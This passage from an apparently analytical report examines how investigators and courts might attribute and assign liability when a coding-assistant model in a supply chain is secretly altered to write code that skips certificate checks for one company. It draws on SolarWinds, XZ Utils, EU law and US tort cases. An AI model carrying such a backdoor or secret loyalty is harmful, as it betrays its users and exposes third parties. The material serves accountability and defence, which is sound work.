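Someone who checked the source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the altered program as its own. Investigators located the change because the tool that made it was still on the build server, where they could work out what it did. By January 2021 they knew the stage and the method in detail, but *How was Orion Compromised?* (2021) noted that how the tool had got into SolarWinds' systems was still unclear. CrowdStrike did not attribute the tool to any known group at the time. Later accounts, including Securelist's, link the attack to APT29, which the US government has connected to Russian intelligence.

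If an intruder had altered the coding assistant on a converter's build server, that server could contain similar evidence of a file swap, but poisoned training data would leave no swapped file to find.

In the attack on XZ Utils, a free compression program included in many versions of Linux, it was clear almost immediately which account had made the change. According to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, somebody using the name Jia Tan opened a GitHub account in January 2021 and contributed harmless improvements to XZ and other projects. In 2022, other accounts pressed XZ's overworked maintainer to accept help, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, the Jia Tan account added a backdoor aimed at a program for logging in to computers remotely.

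The public history doesn't show who Jia Tan was. Securelist considers three explanations: a small team that planned the attack over several years, one person running several accounts, or a genuine contributor whom others manipulated in early 2024. The account added the malicious code outside its usual working hours, which could mean somebody else was using it, its owner was in a hurry, or a team shared it. The only public clue to a location was an internet address in Singapore, which belonged to a service that hides its users' locations.

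Other clues have the same weakness. Participants in an Openwall mailing-list discussion (2024) tried to infer Jia Tan's location from the time zone and working hours shown in the account's changes. One pointed out that setting a false time zone is much easier than keeping false working hours. BTW Media treats the idea that the accounts pressing the maintainer worked together as a supported inference, not an established fact. The public record of contributions does not establish Jia Tan's real identity, location, employer or motive.

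## Who is responsible when the source of a change is unknown

A court can order a company to pay for the harm an altered model does even if investigators never find out who altered it, because a company can be legally responsible for a change it didn't make. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake, for example, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless.

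The software firm that bought the coding assistant has its most direct claim under its contract with the host. If the host promised the fine-tuner's model and delivered something else, the firm can sue for breach of contract. The firm has to show what the host promised and delivered, but not who disabled the certificate checks. However, the contract may cap the host's liability, and the firm's customers have no contract with the host.

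### Taking over a provider's duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the *provider* of a system, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

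- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of some other AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A coding assistant is not normally high-risk, but if the software firm used it to rank job applicants by their code, the firm would become the provider under the last rule.

A regulator can apply the rules on names and purposes without forensic work, because this information is usually public. The rule on substantial modification is harder to apply because the regulator has to know who modified the system.

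The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. It must hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This could help an investigator find out whether a fault existed before the change. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added fines for companies that fail to cooperate.

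None of this applies yet, because the same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the new *Article 113*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products as a safety component.

The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office inspect a company's premises, copy its records, and order it to keep data and give access to its systems. An order to keep data could stop a host from deleting the logs an investigator needs. But these powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so they are least useful where several companies have handled the model.

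### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (as quoted by PYMNTS). The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original as an indication of such a change.

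A common estimate of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is

*C* ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, *C* is about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold, a third of *C*, is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all the weights on a billion tokens of code would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. Training on 500 harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each would take 2.4 × 10¹⁶, one ten-millionth of the threshold, and editing the chat template would require no training.

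Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed thresholds apply instead if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute. The artificialintelligenceact.eu *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these thresholds as a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is more than a million times the compute that the 500 examples would need.

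Composer 2 appears to be a rare case above the threshold. If Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the total computing, as Cursor's vice-president said, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base model's, or nine times the threshold.

A small harmful fine-tune therefore falls far below the compute criterion, but that criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a secret loyalty in a very widely used model significantly changed its systemic risk. Disabling certificate checks for one company would be unlikely to qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

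Becoming a provider would also have a limited effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier has to document only its own changes and the new training data. This duty doesn't compensate anyone. An honest record would help an investigator, but providers of open-source models are exempt from this kind of documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

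The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, governs compensation. It makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault, and it defines software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

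Member states have to write the new rules into national law, and a directive normally binds companies only after they do. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other states had drafts.

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. The software firm therefore can't use the directive to recover its own costs, but a customer who is an individual might have a claim.

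Suppose the firm builds the assistant into a consumer app that writes and runs small backup programs. A program for the affected company's cameras skips the certificate check. An intruder takes over the connection and destroys a customer's only copies of their family photographs. The customer could claim for the lost data. If the intruder had only copied the photographs, this would be a breach of privacy, which the directive doesn't cover.

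The customer has to prove that the app was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A security weakness can make a product defective. The firm is liable for faulty components that it built into its app, and the intruder's part in the damage does not reduce the firm's liability. The customer can therefore recover the loss from the firm even if no one knows at which stage the checks were disabled.

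The customer could also sue other companies in the chain, though each would have its own defences.

| Party | When the customer could hold it liable | What it could try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Its app was defective, even if the fault came from a component | The defect probably arose after release and outside its control |
| Host | Its service counts as a component of the app and was defective | The design of the app caused the problem |
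| Converter | It supplied the files commercially, and they were defective | The defect is in a part that the conversion did not affect |
| Fine-tuner or developer | It supplied its model commercially, and that model was already defective | The defect probably did not exist when it released the model |
| Hub | It counts as a distributor and fails to name its supplier in time | It did not supply the files commercially |

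The converter's defence applies if the conversion was a *substantial modification*, which makes whoever carried it out a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Unlike the test in the AI Act's guidelines, this one doesn't depend on how much computing the change took. An edited template that makes the assistant write unsafe code could meet it, while an ordinary conversion to 4 bits might not.

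These defences give companies a reason to keep evidence. A fine-tuner can argue that the defect probably came later if its signed release still writes safe code. A converter whose account was stolen could argue that it never put the altered files on the market, but it would have to prove this.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe might support this defence. The defence would be weaker for the coding assistant, because a test that included the company's name would have revealed the unsafe code. Member states are allowed to exclude it, and Reed Smith notes that Finland does.

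### Free models and unnamed suppliers

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in an open repository doesn't count as supplying it to the market unless the uploader does so as part of a business. If the converter is a hobbyist who uploads models for free, the customer probably can't sue them under the directive. The software firm would still be liable for building the hobbyist's files into its app.

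A developer that releases free weights to attract customers to its paid service might still be liable, because the exemption does not cover products that a company gives away as part of its business. It is also unclear how many open models count as open-source software. The directive describes such software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and pass on, but some model licences restrict use, and many developers keep their training code and data private.

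Distributors can usually be held liable only when the claimant can't identify a manufacturer, importer or similar party in the EU. The claimant can then ask the distributor to name one, or to name whoever supplied the product. If the distributor doesn't do so within one month, it becomes liable.

If the host counted as a distributor, it could avoid liability by naming the hub or account that supplied the files. If the hub also counted as a distributor, the customer could then ask it who supplied them. Each answer identifies only the previous supplier in the chain, not whoever made the change. The directive doesn't make clear whether a hub that knows only an account name has identified anyone. According to Reed Smith, Denmark plans to keep its own rule, which lets distributors avoid liability by proving that they did not make the product dangerous.

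### Disclosure and presumptions

A customer who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents, such as a readable summary of its server logs. The court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. The directive's disclosure rules don't cover companies outside the lawsuit, so getting a hub's login records could depend on national law.

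A court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence it has to disclose, if the product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if the product obviously malfunctions in normal use. Failing to log events as the law requires counts as a violation of the safety rules.

The court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The customer then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the customer doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

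Such a presumption doesn't identify the entry point. If a court presumes that the consumer app was defective, it still has to consider separately whether the fine-tuner's release was defective. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can recover the full amount from any of them. That company can then try to recover money from the others, when the source of the change matters again.

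Late discovery harms a customer's claim less than it harms an investigation, because the three-year period for suing starts only when the customer knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company that can be held liable. The customer must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or within 25 years if the injury is slow to appear.

### Several possible defendants in American law

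In an American civil case, the claimant normally has to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the harm. In the earlier calculation without the fine-tuner's release, the converter had a 51.9% chance of being the source, just over half. If there was also a 20% chance that someone else was using the converter's account, the chance that the converter made the change would fall to 41.5%. Even when the probability is above half, courts are often reluctant to decide a case on probabilities alone.

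California's Supreme Court relaxed the usual rule in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired shotguns toward a third, Charles Summers. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could show whose gun it came from. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the other had fired the shot. It reasoned that both had been negligent and that, under the usual rule, both might escape liability and leave an innocent person without compensation.

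This rule fits a model chain only if every defendant was careless towards the victim. It does not fit if the converter planted a harmful template and the fine-tuner, unlike the second hunter, did nothing wrong. It might apply if both had separately trained the assistant on unchecked data containing the unsafe code, and the evidence could not show whose training produced the behaviour.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court heard the case of Judith Sindell, who had developed tumours and blamed DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell could not identify the one that made her mother's pills. The court would not apply the *Summers* rule because the actual manufacturer might not be among the companies she had sued. Instead, it let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a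 part of the damages equal to its market share unless it could prove it had not made the pills.

Suppose a company made 30% of the pills, and 1,000 people are each entitled to $1 million. The company pays each person $300,000, or $300 million in total. If its pills caused about 300 of the injuries, it would have paid about the same total had everyone known which pills they took. The total is roughly right because the companies sold the same drug with the same risk, though the amount paid to each person may be wrong.

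A developer, a fine-tuner and a host don't sell interchangeable products, so their market shares can't be compared. Hopkins and colleagues observe that AI components don't stay separate, which makes liability harder to assign. Dividing liability by market share might work if a host had spread its requests among equally defective copies from several converters and kept no record of which copy answered which user. A court could then divide the damages by each copy's share of the requests.

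A court could also divide damages in proportion to the probability that each party was the source. In the earlier example, the converter would pay $519,000 of a $1 million loss and the fine-tuner would pay $444,000. But that $75,000 difference would come entirely from the investigator's starting guesses, which would be a poor reason to make one company pay more.

An older California case, *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), may be closer to the problem of missing records. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court held that those in charge of the patient could be called on to explain what had happened. A buyer who can't see what the host or the fine-tuner did is in a similar position. However, the hospital staff had all been responsible for the same unconscious patient, while companies in a model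 supply chain may never have dealt with each other or with the buyer.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

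California's definition includes unauthorised changes to a model's weights, but only if they result in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from catastrophic risks, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A coding assistant that exposed one company's traffic would probably not qualify. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so most fine-tuners and converters do not have to report anything.

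The reports would also contain little forensic evidence. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't ask for hashes, logs or earlier versions of the model. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request. They would help attribution mainly by showing when a developer knew of a problem and by alerting officials who might ask for more.

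### A shared investigation

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US Department of Homeland Security set up an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI. Leading developers and national security agencies would use it to share information about threats. Banking and other industries already have such centres.

After the July 2026 intrusion, a shared list of stolen credentials and server addresses might have let Hugging Face and OpenAI connect their evidence earlier. But the centre would also need hubs, hosts and converters as members to help with an altered model, because leading developers and government agencies alone would have no record of how the 4-bit coding assistant reached its host.

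Companies may hesitate to hand over evidence that could later help someone sue them. One solution is to follow the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. It lets manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. A similar body for AI could look for the entry point and leave compensation to the courts. It would have to keep suspects from steering the inquiry, since a participant might have made the change, as in the ByteDance case.

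### How much to ask of hosts and hubs

Much of the burden can reasonably fall on hosts and hubs, because they are easier to find than an anonymous uploader, earn money from the models, and can keep records that nobody else has. Some of those records need little storage. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes of 100 files for each of two million models would take up 6.4 gigabytes. A host could also record which files it loaded and when.

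Making hubs pay for every hidden defect is harder to justify. A hub can't test millions of models for triggers it doesn't know, and Hugging Face's scans did not flag the harmful templates that Fogel and colleagues built. Hopkins and colleagues write that a company may be unable to reverse what an earlier party did to a model, and may have to change suppliers instead. If their liability were unlimited, hubs might accept uploads only from large companies, and small publishers could move to sites that keep no records.

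A duty to keep records and name suppliers is a lighter burden and would directly help investigators. But a hub that must identify uploaders has to collect personal information, including from people with good reasons to publish anonymously. A hub could reduce this problem by requiring verified identities only from accounts whose models reach a certain number of downloads, though an attacker targeting a single victim could stay below that number.
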